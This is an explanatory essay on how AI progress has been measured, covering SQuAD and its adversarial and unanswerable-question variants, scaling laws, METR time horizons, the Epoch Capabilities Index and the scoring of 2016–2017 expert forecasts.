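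The stricter metric is exact match, the share of questions where the system's answer is identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". The other is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system answers "monsoon trough", the answer scores 0 on exact match but 67% on F1, because all of its words are in the reference but it has only half of the reference's words, not counting "the".

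Progress was fast, as the scores on Stanford's leaderboard show. The first row is from the original paper, which used a slightly earlier version of the data.

| Date | Developer | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Stanford | 40.4% | 51.0% |
| August 2016 | Singapore Management University | 60.5% | 70.7% |
| November 2016 | Salesforce | 71.6% | 80.4% |
| July 2017 | Harbin Institute of Technology and iFLYTEK | 77.8% | 85.3% |
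| 3 January 2018 | Microsoft | 82.7% | 88.5% |
| 5 January 2018 | Alibaba | 82.4% | 88.6% |
| 26 September 2018 | Microsoft | 86.0% | 91.7% |
| October 2018 | Google | 87.4% | 93.2% |
| *People* | | *82.3%* | *91.2%* |

Rajpurkar and colleagues expected the remaining gap to be harder to close. They were right in that the first 11 points gained after August 2016 took two months and the next 11 took 14 months. Even so, machines passed the human exact-match score only 19 months after the benchmark appeared.

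The Chinese technology company Alibaba publicised its result as a first. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension* quotes its chief language scientist on "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), a Bloomberg report, gave the impression that the system had answered more than 100,000 questions, but most of those were training material. Microsoft's score was slightly higher and is dated earlier on the leaderboard. It beat the human score by 0.35 points, or about 35 of some 10,000 test questions, which could easily be chance. On F1, machines stayed behind people for another eight months.

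The human score was also a low estimate of human reading ability. Each test question had at least three answers from different workers, and Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second as the human attempt and the others as the reference. A machine could match any of the answers, including the second, which gave it an extra chance to be right. The workers who supplied the extra answers had a recommended pace of 24 seconds per question. Most of the human mismatches came from including or leaving out inessential words, as in the monsoon example, so a system could gain points by learning how much text the workers usually highlighted.

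Other measurements gave different human scores. The first version of the data had a human exact-match score of 77.0%, and *NewsQA* (2016) reports a human F1 of 80.7% on SQuAD, measured by another method. By that F1 score, machines would have passed people in January 2017. But Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) found that a strong human baseline still matched or exceeded the SQuAD systems of their time, well after the announcements of 2018.

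### Why this was not human reading

The answer to every SQuAD question is a quotation from the accompanying paragraph, so a system never has to compose an answer or decide whether there is one. It can often succeed by finding a phrase of the right type near words from the question. If the question begins with "when" and the paragraph contains one date, the system can return that date without understanding much else.

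*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested for this shortcut by adding a distracting sentence to each paragraph. Software changed names, numbers and other key words in the question, generated a false answer of the same type as the true one, and combined them into a statement. Online workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that conflicted with the true answer. One question asked which quarterback had played in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. A leading system correctly answered "John Elway" from the original paragraph. When Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

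"Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems" (2017) tested 16 published systems on 1,000 questions. It tried adding up to five different distracting sentences to the passage for each question, one at a time, and counted each system's worst answer. The average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. Human F1 fell from 92.6% to 79.5% under the same rule, but much of that drop came from ordinary mistakes, which are more likely to show up when only the worst of several answers counts.

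In the fairer comparison, which uses one randomly chosen distractor per question, people lost 3.4 points and the systems lost an average of 29. When the distractors were instead meaningless strings of words tuned against each system, the average score for four systems fell to 6.7%.

With one distractor, the simplest of the 16 systems scored 30.4% and the best 56.0%. Better systems were also better at ignoring distractors, so these tests don't show that the rise on SQuAD was an illusion. But readers couldn't tell from a near-human score on ordinary questions how badly a system would do when the wording was misleading. The distractor results came out six months before the headlines about superhuman reading.

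A second problem was that systems answered questions even when the paragraph didn't contain the answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added more than 50,000 unanswerable questions that workers had written to resemble answerable ones. A system from the Allen Institute for AI that scored 85.8% F1 on the first benchmark scored 66.3% on SQuAD 2.0, where people scored 89.5%.

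Changing the source of the text also lowered scores. Miller and colleagues wrote new test questions in the SQuAD style. They found no sign that the systems had overfitted to the original Wikipedia test, but the systems' average F1 fell by 3.8 points on newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while the human baseline barely fell.

In mid-2017, Eckersley and Nasser's assessment of the field was more cautious than those in later headlines. They wrote that reading tests harder than bAbI, a set of simple reasoning exercises, were generally unsolved, though progress was fairly promising. Even bAbI was solved only with 10,000 training examples per task, not with 1,000.

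### Pretraining

The systems at the top of the SQuAD leaderboard in early 2017 learned mostly from SQuAD's own questions. Pretraining reduced this dependence on labelled examples. A network first learns to predict words in a huge collection of ordinary, unlabelled text, and then trains briefly on the task itself.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described the Google network that made the method standard. The network learned from the words on both sides of a gap and needed only one extra layer to adapt to a new task. It raised the record on the GLUE language tasks by 7.7 points to 80.5%, and the best F1 on SQuAD 2.0 by 5.1 points to 83.1%. The gain on the original SQuAD was only 1.5 points because scores there were already close to the ceiling, so the benchmark that readers had followed most closely showed little of the improvement.

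In January 2017, Constantin could not have predicted this break, because a curve of past records contains no information about a method that nobody has yet tried at scale. By the end of the year, a reader who compared individual leaderboard entries could have found a clue. In September, a system from the Allen Institute for AI scored 72.1% on exact match. In November, the institute entered a version that added ELMo, a component pretrained on ordinary text, and the score rose to 78.6%. That gain of 6.4 points was larger than the record's rise between January and July.

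Pretraining later raised scores on the benchmarks Constantin had used, though unevenly. On the sentence-ranking test, the record rose from 0.780 in 2016 to 0.950 in 2020, closing more than three-quarters of the gap to a perfect score. SAT analogies were harder. *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV* (2021) reports only 41.2% for BERT, even after tuning, and finds that older, simpler word representations usually beat it.

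OpenAI's GPT-3 did better. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), it got 65.2% of the analogies right after seeing a few solved examples, more than 10 points above a model about a thirteenth of its size. Without examples, GPT-3 got 53.7%, slightly less than Turney's 2006 method.

Performance on school science exams followed a similar course. Eckersley and Nasser listed the Allen Institute's Aristo system at 57.9% on middle-school questions without diagrams. *From ‘F’ to ‘A’ on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* describes how Aristo began with search, statistics and automatically extracted rules, and how large-scale language modelling came to account for most of its performance.

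### Plotting error against data

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, December 2017) provided better evidence about the future of language systems by plotting error against the amount of training data instead of the date. The researchers, at Baidu, took strong existing model designs for four kinds of task and trained them on samples of the data that roughly doubled in size at each step. At each size they searched for the best-fitting model and tested it on the same held-out material. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time.

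In every case the results followed a power law over a wide range:

error = α × m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, α is a constant, and β is a negative number that determines how quickly the error falls. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the graph is a straight line with slope β. The table shows what each measured slope implies.

| Task | β | Fall in error from ten times the data |
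|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (top-1 error) | −0.309 | 51% |
| Speech recognition (wrong characters) | −0.299 | 50% |
| Translation (wrong words or word parts) | −0.128 | 26% |
| Predicting the next word (average loss) | −0.066 | 14% |

The last row uses a different measure of error, so it is not strictly comparable, but the first three rows suggest another explanation for the pattern Constantin noticed. Halving the error takes about ten times as much data in speech recognition and about 225 times as much in translation. Deep learning therefore improved faster on images and sound, but it also improved on language, though each improvement required far more text. Unlabeled text was plentiful, and the computing power available for training was growing quickly.

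Better designs lowered the whole line without making it steeper. Two quite different types of word-prediction network had slopes within about 1% of each other. The best model size also grew predictably with the amount of data, but more slowly. For one word-prediction design, the best model was about five times as large when there was ten times as much data.

The straight line has limits at both ends. With fewer than about 25 photographs per category, the image networks did no better than guessing. The 4,076 training pairs for paraphrase detection may also have been too few, which would explain the flat results for neural networks, though Hestness and colleagues did not test that task. At the other end, they expected some error to remain however much data a system had, because some labels are wrong and some examples are ambiguous. Their largest models also drifted above the line, which they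 thought was because those models were hard to train.

A reader with both kinds of graph in December 2017 would have had good reason to expect language systems to keep improving as their data and size grew. The timing would still have been uncertain, because it depended on how much developers chose to spend. Each line described only one task, so nothing in the graphs suggested that a network trained to predict words would become good at answering questions.

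The conjecture about symbols now looks wrong in its broad form. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had that month released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs came with versions for a program that checks every logical step. Constantin asked only about the algorithms of January 2017, before the transformer, so the proofs don't settle whether those algorithms could have done the same with more data and compute.

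### How long a language benchmark lasts

After systems quickly passed the human score on SQuAD, researchers made harder tests. SuperGLUE, a more difficult collection of the same kind as GLUE, replaced it in 2019. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. The table shows how long it took for a system to pass the human score on each test.

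| Benchmark | Released | Human score passed | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (exact match) | June 2016 | January 2018 | 19 |
| GLUE | April 2018 | June 2019 | 14 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | June 2018 | March 2019 | 9 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | January 2021 | 20 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | December 2023 | 39 |

All of these tests lasted much less time than the SAT analogies, on which machines took 17 years to clearly pass the estimated human score. The times in the table don't steadily shorten, though, and MMLU lasted longest. Each new test was harder than the last, so systems would still be improving even if every test lasted equally long. The human scores also measure different things. MMLU's 89.8% is an estimate for experts answering in their own fields, and a single person would score far lower across all 57 subjects.

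A benchmark can also have little room left to measure improvement in one type of system and still be useful for another. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that the best specially trained system scored 89.0% on SuperGLUE, within a point of the human score, while GPT-3 scored 71.8% with a few examples and no special training.

Even so, Stanford HAI's 2026 report found that some newer tests have saturated within months. One likely cause is that developers concentrate on whichever test still shows differences between their systems.

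Humanity's Last Exam was meant to stay hard for longer. Long Phan and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, released it in January 2025 with difficult questions from experts in many disciplines. The best system in their paper scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. That system could use tools, which the systems in the original tests could not, so the two scores do not measure exactly the same ability, but tools alone are unlikely to account for a rise of 66 points in 22 months.

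The exam's makers have since issued a refined version with 1,000 questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, measured Claude Opus 5.5's score on it at 68%, so the new version started with about a third of the scale left for improvement.

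## What had no benchmark in 2017: dialogue, common sense and general ability

Reading comprehension had benchmark curves in 2017, though they were misleading. The first AI Index report had no measure of dialogue, common-sense reasoning or planning. It warned that people tend to start tracking an ability once systems are improving at it, which makes AI as a whole look more successful than it is. Alan Mackworth, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, called this the streetlight fallacy, after the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there.

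Suppose systems gain 10 points a year on three abilities and nothing on seven others. If only the first three have benchmarks, every benchmark curve rises and the average measured gain is 10 points a year, while the average across all ten abilities is 3.

### Abilities without a curve

Grace had described the problem in 2013, using speech recognition as an example. A program's accuracy in one setting is easier to measure than the number of settings it works in, weighted by how often people would want to use it in each. Systems later matched professional transcribers on Switchboard's telephone calls while still failing in noisy rooms. Grace still thought a biased sample had some use, reasoning that a trend that holds across a wide range of problems probably holds outside that range, and that a sample of fast-improving problems shows how fast progress can be.

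The same bias can also hide progress, because an ability that nobody measures can improve a great deal before any benchmark shows it. A reader who looked only at the curves of 2017 would have overestimated how much AI could do at the time, and would have had no warning of improvements in dialogue.

Dialogue is hard to test because each remark depends on the previous one, and many replies are acceptable. Eckersley and Nasser used results from the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest based on an easier version of the Turing test. A judge chats online and tries to tell a computer from a person. From 2014 the organisers also gave every entrant a standard set of questions and marked each answer plausible, semi-plausible or implausible. They had to change the questions every year, so scores from different years were not directly comparable, as with BLEU scores on different news articles. Eckersley and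 Nasser suggested also giving each year's questions to the best entrants of earlier years.

Their notebook also lists abilities they had no metric for, such as learning an important fact from a single example, or learning a new task without getting worse at an old one. Writing a program from a plain-language description did have one good dataset, made from the code for cards in two fantasy card games, but they called the problem "very unsolved". Nine years later, the best-known attempt to chart AI's general progress uses mostly programming tasks.

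### From narrow curves to general AI

Constantin looked for estimates of how well systems could transfer an ability from one domain to another, but found none. Since the jumps in image and speech recognition might have come from extra processing power, Constantin saw no evidence that general AI was near.

This conclusion is easy to misread as evidence that general AI was far away. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows the difference:

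new odds = old odds × P(evidence if near) / P(evidence if far)

The curves for separate tasks could have looked much the same whether general AI was five years away or fifty, because none of the tests measured generality. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the evidence barely changes the odds. Constantin was right that the data didn't show general AI approaching, but they didn't show that it was distant either.

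Brundage had somewhat more direct evidence. In March 2016 he wrote that progress so far had mostly produced general methods for building narrow systems, rather than general methods for building general systems. DeepMind's Atari agents illustrate the distinction, because a separate copy was trained for each game. Brundage argued that progress on the first kind of method need not bring much progress on the second, which required transfer learning, the use of knowledge from one task in another. He wrote that transfer learning had "yet to have its Atari/AlphaGo moment". He suggested that people modeling AI progress should measure the generality of systems separately from the generality of methods.

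This was good evidence about 2016, when no general system existed, but much weaker evidence about the following decade, because a breakthrough could come soon. In 2018, models pretrained on ordinary text could apply what they had learned to many language tasks, and by 2020 GPT-3 could attempt new tasks after seeing a few examples. Whether the algorithms of January 2017 were already progressing toward these abilities depends on how much the transformer differs from earlier networks.

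Eckersley and Nasser's notebook also included a test of generality, an unsolved metric that required a single system to solve all the other solved problems in the notebook. General-purpose models can now translate, answer science questions, label photographs and write software, which covers most of what the metric was meant to test. A strict reading is harder to satisfy, since GPT-5.4 still scored below a 2014 network design on ImageNet's original labels. The notebook also doesn't specify whether a system that runs Stockfish to choose its chess moves counts as one system or two.

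### Measuring tasks by human working time

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, later tried to draw one long curve for tasks of very different difficulty. No benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and hard enough for the models of 2025, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and ranked the tasks by how long they take a person. The shortest are 66 fragments of programming work that take 1 to 30 seconds. The longest include research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

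Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, and may finish in minutes. METR estimates the horizon in three steps:

1. People with relevant expertise attempt the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
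2. The model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.

One way to write the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success), and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model completes a third of tasks that are twice as long as its horizon and 80% of tasks that are a quarter as long as its horizon.

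Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and estimated it at around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The table shows later estimates for several models. The last estimate comes from Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and the others come from Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
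|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months. METR (2026) reports similar growth after revising its set of tasks in January 2026. The revision left the doubling time for the whole period at 196 days but lowered the estimate for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The margins of error overlap, so the recent rate is less certain than the long-run one.

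The method fixes two problems with the older curves. METR can add longer tasks when models master the first ones, so the curve can continue. The scale's unit also has a meaning outside the test, unlike an Elo or BLEU point.

Marcus objects that 50% is a low standard, since most employers want reliable work, and that the tasks cover only software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80% horizons, which are much shorter. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon, so its β is close to 1. If the same curve held at higher success rates, its horizon would be about 50 minutes at 95% and 10 minutes at 99%. As Marcus points out, there is no data to check this.

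### Which tasks, and whose time

A horizon is hard to estimate for a model that can do nearly every task in the test. By January 2026, METR had few tasks left that the newest models failed. Its estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

The human baseline also remains a problem. The older curves had one human score, drawn as a line, while METR needs a human time for every task. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that these times come from a very small and biased sample of people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the times could matter. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons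 by 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, because it multiplies every horizon by that factor too and their ratios stay the same. An error that varies with task length would change the trend. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, it would underestimate how long those tasks take a typical expert, and the true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

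Longer tasks are also not always harder for a machine. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed across tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, and rose almost steadily outside that range. Extending a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

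This doesn't account for the recent speed-up. In Lee's figures, the horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, mostly in the range where Fithian found it easy to extend. It then doubled about every three and a half months up to Claude Opus 4.6, in a range where it was harder to extend. Adjusting for difficulty would probably make the speed-up look larger, though the last data point is too uncertain to show by how much.

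The choice of tasks is a more serious weakness, and another example of the streetlight fallacy. Witkin lists differences between the tasks and real work that METR itself acknowledges. Software marks every task automatically, which leaves little room for open-ended problems or value judgements. The tasks don't involve working or competing with anyone else, they seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, but the data for many of them were less reliable.

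METR changed its tests again in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities relevant to AI research as improving fast and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

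These results support the suspicion that the original curve measured what AI was better at. They don't show that judgement is improving slowly, because a low score at one date can't show a rate of change. On SQuAD, for example, the first system found only 40% of the exact answers, but others passed the human score 19 months later.

### Linking many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI built a broader curve without using human time. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, from a large table of scores with many gaps. This is the approach with which Ho, Denain and colleagues placed 179 models on one scale. The formula is:

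expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A program searches for the values that best fit all the scores at once. The formula has the same form as the Elo rating formula, with the benchmark in place of the opponent.

A small example has three models and two tests. We set a to 1 for both tests and the difficulty of the easy test to 0.

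| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | – | 1 |
| Middle | 95% | 50% | 3 |
| New | – | 88% | 5 |

The middle model's 95% on the easy test gives it an ability of 3. It scores 50% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty must also be 3. The new model's 88% on the hard test puts it 2 points higher, at 5. The old and new models have never taken the same test, but they can be placed on one scale only because the middle model took both tests. By the formula, the old model would score about 12% on the hard test. Real scores never fit this neatly, so the estimates come with errors.

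Linking tests in this way largely solves saturation. When one benchmark reaches its ceiling, the curve can continue on a harder one, as long as some models have been tested on both. Linking also removes the human baseline, which ends the arguments about whose score to use.

But the scale has no natural unit. As with chess ratings, a steady rise on this scale could be exponential growth on another, equally consistent one, so the index ranks models more reliably than it measures the gaps between them. It also gives each model a single ability score, so the score of a model that is excellent with text and poor with images depends on how many tests of each kind are in the table.

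The index has the same streetlight problem as the benchmarks in it. Epoch AI used ECI as one of four measures in a study of whether progress had sped up, and found a clear acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Developers can train a model by trial and error on programming and mathematics, where software can confirm a correct answer, and these subjects are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks.

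The same caution applies within companies. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR examined Anthropic's own version of the index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's warning that the index measures easily verified tasks and may overstate the real gain. The earlier rate may also have been unusually low, which would inflate the ratio.

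### Hours on a benchmark and hours at work

Because an ECI score has no everyday meaning, people convert it into a time horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five ECI points. He compares the converted horizons with internal data from Google and OpenAI. On real work, models were 80% reliable on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The converted horizons were 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours.

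Part of this gap comes from the choice of human baseline. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' figures are based on such experts, the unexplained gap shrinks to a factor of three or four, which the untidiness of real work could easily explain.

Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on benchmarks implied. This is harder to explain by the choice of human baseline, because a constant difference in people's speed would not affect the growth rate. But employees may also give a better model vaguer or more difficult work, which would hold down its success rate even as it improved. Separating slower improvement from harder work would take another benchmark, made up of a fixed sample of real tasks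 that researchers give to each new model.

### Average scores and consistency

A score based on one try at each question doesn't show how consistent a model is. Suppose a model answers 97% of questions correctly on a single try. If it always fails on the same 3%, it will answer 97% of the questions correctly five times in a row. If it has a 3% chance of an error on every question, and the errors are independent, it will answer only about 86% of the questions correctly all five times (0.97^5 ≈ 0.86).

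A 50% time horizon can also hide inconsistency. One model may always complete half of the hour-long tasks and always fail the rest, while another completes each one half the time. Both have a one-hour horizon, but a user could safely give the first model the tasks it is known to complete, and would have to check the second model's work every time.

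## Forecasts made in 2016 and 2017, and how they came out

Brundage attached a probability to each forecast he made in January 2017, so readers can score them as a set. In the summer of 2016, several hundred machine-learning researchers had given dates for a longer list of milestones. Most of these forecasts rested on judgement, and a few extended a measured trend.

### The Brier score and Brundage's record

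The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given to each event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% adds 0.04 to the sum if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Exaggerating confidence raises the expected penalty. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

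| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Came true? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score of 300–500% | 80% | yes | 0.04 |
| Best median Atari score of 400–500% | 60% | yes | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | yes | 0.16 |
| A3C's Atari score with 5% of its data | 70% | yes | 0.09 |
| No human-level AI | 95% | yes | 0.0025 |
| No human defeats AlphaGo in a match | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
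| Over 120% of human level in Labyrinth | 60% | yes | 0.16 |
| Over 120% in Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | no | 0.49 |
| An impressive result in transfer learning | 70% | no | 0.49 |
| Two named methods contribute to that result | 60% | void | 0.36 |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | no | 0.36 |
| Deep learning in a top-three StarCraft program | 60% | no | 0.36 |

Brundage calculated a score of 0.22, which he called slightly better than chance. That is the sum of the squared gaps, 2.68, divided by 12. But one of the twelve terms comes from the side forecast about transfer-learning methods, which he had declared void and said he would not count. The other eleven average 0.21.

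Some of the verdicts were close. To judge the forecast for Labyrinth, DeepMind's set of three-dimensional game tasks, Brundage had to remove two newer tasks from a published average so that he was comparing results on the same tasks. The best StarCraft program with deep learning came fourth in the annual tournament, one place below the forecast. For transfer learning he consulted the researcher Sebastian Ruder, who saw significant progress but no single achievement that experts would agree on.

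The score makes Brundage look less reliable than he was. His probabilities implied that about 7.75 of his eleven forecasts would come true, and seven did. Even if every probability had been exactly right, his expected score would have been about 0.19, because he mostly gave probabilities of 60% or 70%, and forecasts at those levels often fail. With only eleven forecasts, we can conclude little more than that he was not wildly overconfident.

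The four Atari forecasts in which he used data average 0.11, and the other eight terms average 0.28. This comparison is fragile evidence for extrapolation, despite the large gap. Two of the four forecasts are nested, since any median between 400% and 500% also lies between 300% and 500%. He also admitted that he had not looked closely at the data behind the forecast about learning speed.

Bellemare's objection about compute is a larger problem. If only results with the same compute as earlier papers count, the two median forecasts and the mean forecast become false. The average score for the four Atari forecasts is then 0.36, and the score for all twelve terms rises to 0.31, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time.

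Brundage noticed that he had overestimated progress in every forecast he got wrong. He thought this was partly because of how he had worded the forecasts. "Over 120%" has no upper limit, for example, so that forecast could only be wrong if progress was slower than he expected. He suspected that he had trusted optimistic experts partly because he spent much of his time with people worried about AI's effects on society, some of whom worried because they expected fast progress. He decided to seek out more sceptics.

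His forecasts had been more accurate in fields he knew well, and more accurate when he relied on measured trends than on his sense of which topics were "hot". Transfer learning had been fashionable in 2016, but researchers are also drawn to problems because they are difficult and interesting. He could not say whether 0.22 was a good score, because nobody knew how predictable AI progress was and nobody else had answered the same questions.

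### Putting error bars on a trend

Brundage suggested that future forecasters add error bars to their trends, using the work of Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, who studied the costs of technologies such as transistors and solar panels. They treated the logarithm of a cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + shock

Each year's value y is the previous year's value plus a constant drift μ and a random shock. On a logarithmic scale, a constant drift means a constant percentage change. Shocks accumulate, so an unusually good year permanently shifts the expected path. The forecast therefore starts from the latest value, not from a line fitted through the whole record. For a date τ years ahead:

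forecast = y(now) + μτ

standard deviation = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, and m is the number of changes in the record. The term τ comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from uncertainty about the drift. The second term is larger when the forecast covers a longer period than the record.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies by making forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at the time. They found that it described well how forecast errors grow with time. But they had left out 13 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement, so the test is little help in estimating how often a field fails to improve at all.

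The same calculation works for the winning ImageNet errors from 2010 to 2016. In natural logarithms, the six yearly changes are −0.09, −0.45, −0.34, −0.56, −0.62 and −0.18. Their average is −0.373, a fall of 31% a year, and their standard deviation is 0.21. Starting from the 3.0% error of 2016, the forecast for 2017 is:

3.0% × e^(−0.373) ≈ 2.1%

The standard deviation of the forecast is 0.21 × √(1 + 1/6), or 0.23. On the original scale, this gives a range of about 1.6% to 2.6%. The winner's actual error was 2.25%, well inside that range. A straight line fitted to all seven logarithms would have given 1.9%, slightly further from the actual error.

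This is a modest success, because six changes are not enough to estimate either the drift or the shocks well. Farmer and Lafond allow for small samples by using Student's t distribution, which has wider tails than the bell curve. With that correction, the 95% range for 2017 runs from 1.2% to 3.7%, which covers anything from a 60% cut in the error to a substantial increase.

The method forecasts an error of 0.07% for 2026, ten years ahead. The standard deviation at that distance is 0.21 × √(10 + 100/6), or 1.08, which is a factor of about 3 in either direction and gives a range of 0.02% to 0.21%. Farmer and Lafond also found that shocks in one year tend to carry over into the next. If half of each shock carried over here, the factor would be 4 instead of 3.

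Even the upper end of the simpler range is below 0.3%, the lowest estimate of the share of wrong labels in ImageNet. To reach 0.07%, a system would have to include at least three-quarters of the wrong labels among its guesses. This is not impossible, because systems learn some of the labellers' habits, but such a score would no longer measure how well they recognise objects. The error bars don't account for this possibility, since they cover only random variation around a continuing trend.

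### What machine-learning researchers expected in 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked researchers for estimates instead of extending curves. In May and June 2016 they invited 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views on it would not be more likely to answer. Respondents had somewhat fewer citations than non-respondents, but the groups were similar on most other characteristics the team checked.

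Grace and colleagues' main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, which they defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three points on a curve of probability against time. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a probability of 10% after nine years and 50% after 45 years, in 2061.

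Small changes in wording had large effects on the forecasts. Some respondents were instead asked when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which is nearly the same condition. On average, they gave this a 50% chance of happening within 122 years. Respondents also gave later dates for the automation of AI research than for machines outperforming people at every task, which would seem to include AI research. The median for AI research ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on where respondents had studied.

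Answers also depended on whether a question fixed the probability or the date. Levermore (2023) quotes Grace and colleagues as saying that people asked when there would be a 50% chance of machine intelligence gave a median of 40 years, while people asked for its probability within 40 years gave a median of 30%. They had no evidence that either form of question was more accurate, so they averaged the two.

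Forecasts also varied widely with where respondents had taken their first degree. Those who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and citations did not predict the answers. If groups of experts with access to the same research differ by 44 years, an average date is a poor guide to what the evidence supports.

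### Which milestones came early

The survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, which are easier to check. In February 2023, Levermore judged which of them AI laboratories had publicly met. The table lists some of the milestones with the survey's median dates.

| Milestone | Median date | Met by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 2019 | no |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | yes |
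| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2022 | no |
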